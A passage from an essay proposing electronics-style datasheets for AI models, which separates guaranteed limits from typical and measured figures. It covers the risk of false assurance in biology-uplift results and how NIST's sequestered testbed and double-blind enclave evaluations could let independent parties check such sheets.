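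How long a limit lasts depends on its basis. If a developer replaces the model but keeps the same decoding program and proof checker, the new model still can't break the format or deliver an invalid proof. The statistical limit on invoice totals and all the typical values apply only to the old model. A developer that releases a new version every two months could keep the format and proof rows unchanged and retest only the others.

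### False assurance

The specimen sheet gives limits for output format, formal proofs and invoice totals, but leaves the limits for misbehaviour and attacks blank. A hurried reader might see three guarantees and conclude that the model is safe. Developers could reduce this risk by listing the most serious hazards first and printing "no limit" instead of leaving a blank, but some risk would remain because people copy figures without their conditions.

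False assurance would be most dangerous in a datasheet's row for biological weapons, where a test can show only the minimum that a model can do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's tests of how much Claude Mythos 5.2 helps teams with biological work. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

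A better team or better software around the model might score higher than "3 out of 10", which a reader could easily take for a ceiling. The teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which may have held them back. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model doesn't cross the next biology threshold but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what number would have crossed it. A datasheet could list that number beside the result, so readers could see the remaining margin without mistaking the result for a limit.

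### Cards with error bars

Existing model cards might be enough if they gave error bars and test conditions. They would probably be enough for someone choosing between two models. Five of the eight rows in the specimen datasheet have no limit, and a good model card could hold everything in those rows.

An error bar can't replace the other three limits. If a model followed a format in 99.8% of tests, give or take 0.1 points, the customer still has to write software to handle the exceptions, whereas with a limit that holds by design the customer only has to handle incomplete answers. Error bars also don't define an operating range. The invoice row is useful because software sends unfamiliar layouts to a person, and a customer needs to know that as much as the error rate.

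The objection is therefore strongest for general-purpose models, whose published figures are mostly benchmark scores, and weaker for finished products with decoders, checkers or spending caps around the model.

### Lighter versions

Labelling every figure "typical" would take almost no effort and would make it clear that the developer isn't promising the result. Giving typical values would also make some advertising more useful for planning. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that an optional fast mode generates text "up to 2.5 times" faster. That is a maximum, whereas a customer wants a minimum, and it would be true even if most customers got a speed-up of only 1.2 times.

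Chip makers have never agreed on what "typical" means, so each card would need to define it, for example as "the mean of five runs". The word can also lead customers to expect that they will usually see something like the printed figure, but a benchmark may differ from their work by an unknown amount. "Measured" is a more accurate label for benchmark scores.

Developers could also put a letter beside each figure, as Texas Instruments does for its THS4552 amplifier. "D" could stand for a limit guaranteed by design, "S" for screening, "T" for a statistical limit from tests and "M" for a measurement with no limit. Most figures in today's system cards would get an "M". The letters would show readers the basis of each figure without any new testing.

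### Who could check the sheet

The right way to check a limit depends on its basis. For a limit guaranteed by design, an auditor can read the decoding program and try to make it fail. For a limit enforced by screening, a tester can give the checker answers with known mistakes and count how many it accepts. For a statistical limit, the tester needs cases that the developer hasn't seen.

In July 2026, NIST began offering its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a "sequestered testbed" in which model developers can't see the test data (NIST, 2026). Organizations can submit original, private datasets, each with a task. Developers can submit their models, and NIST runs them all on the same data with the same scoring. For each model, NIST will publish the dataset, task, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty.

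Those entries would fill most of a typical-value column, and developers couldn't train on the questions in advance. AITE doesn't provide limits. NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that readers shouldn't expect similar results on new data and tasks, though some generalization may be possible once the agency has many more datasets. It also says that its reports don't endorse any product.

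The programme launched with three tests and results from one model, and it accepts few additions in its first phase. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tests involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they wouldn't check any row of the specimen sheet. NIST hopes to eventually have hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. A group of hospitals or banks could then contribute private data from its own work and get a typical value more relevant to its members than a general benchmark score.

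Participation is voluntary, and some developers may be reluctant to hand over a valuable model, even though NIST promises to protect it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes another arrangement, piloted at Google DeepMind, in which neither the developer's model nor the tester's questions have to be shared with the other side. The model answers the questions inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed to hide its contents even from the computer's operator.

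OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an evaluation of Google's Gemini model by AVERI, an AI auditing organization, and Singapore's AI safety institute. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their prompts or the model's responses. An evaluator could therefore reuse the same questions on the next version without revealing them to the developer. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust that the enclaves kept their data hidden from Google.

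Outsiders can't check hidden questions for ambiguous wording or wrong answers, which makes the test harder for them to judge. The evaluator can still publish how it wrote the questions, how it grades answers and how often its graders disagree. An Eval Factsheet would suit this purpose.

Outside evaluators also need to be independent, and an evaluator that relies on a developer for early access has a reason to avoid offending it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the state of the science and the field's independence.

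To check the datasheet for a public service, an evaluator also has to test the service as a customer. A model submitted to NIST or sealed in an enclave is a known version, but a customer's request may pass through safeguards or go to a fallback model. The evaluator could buy an ordinary account, run the same hidden questions through it and compare the score with the known version's. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the datasheet describes a different product from the one on sale.
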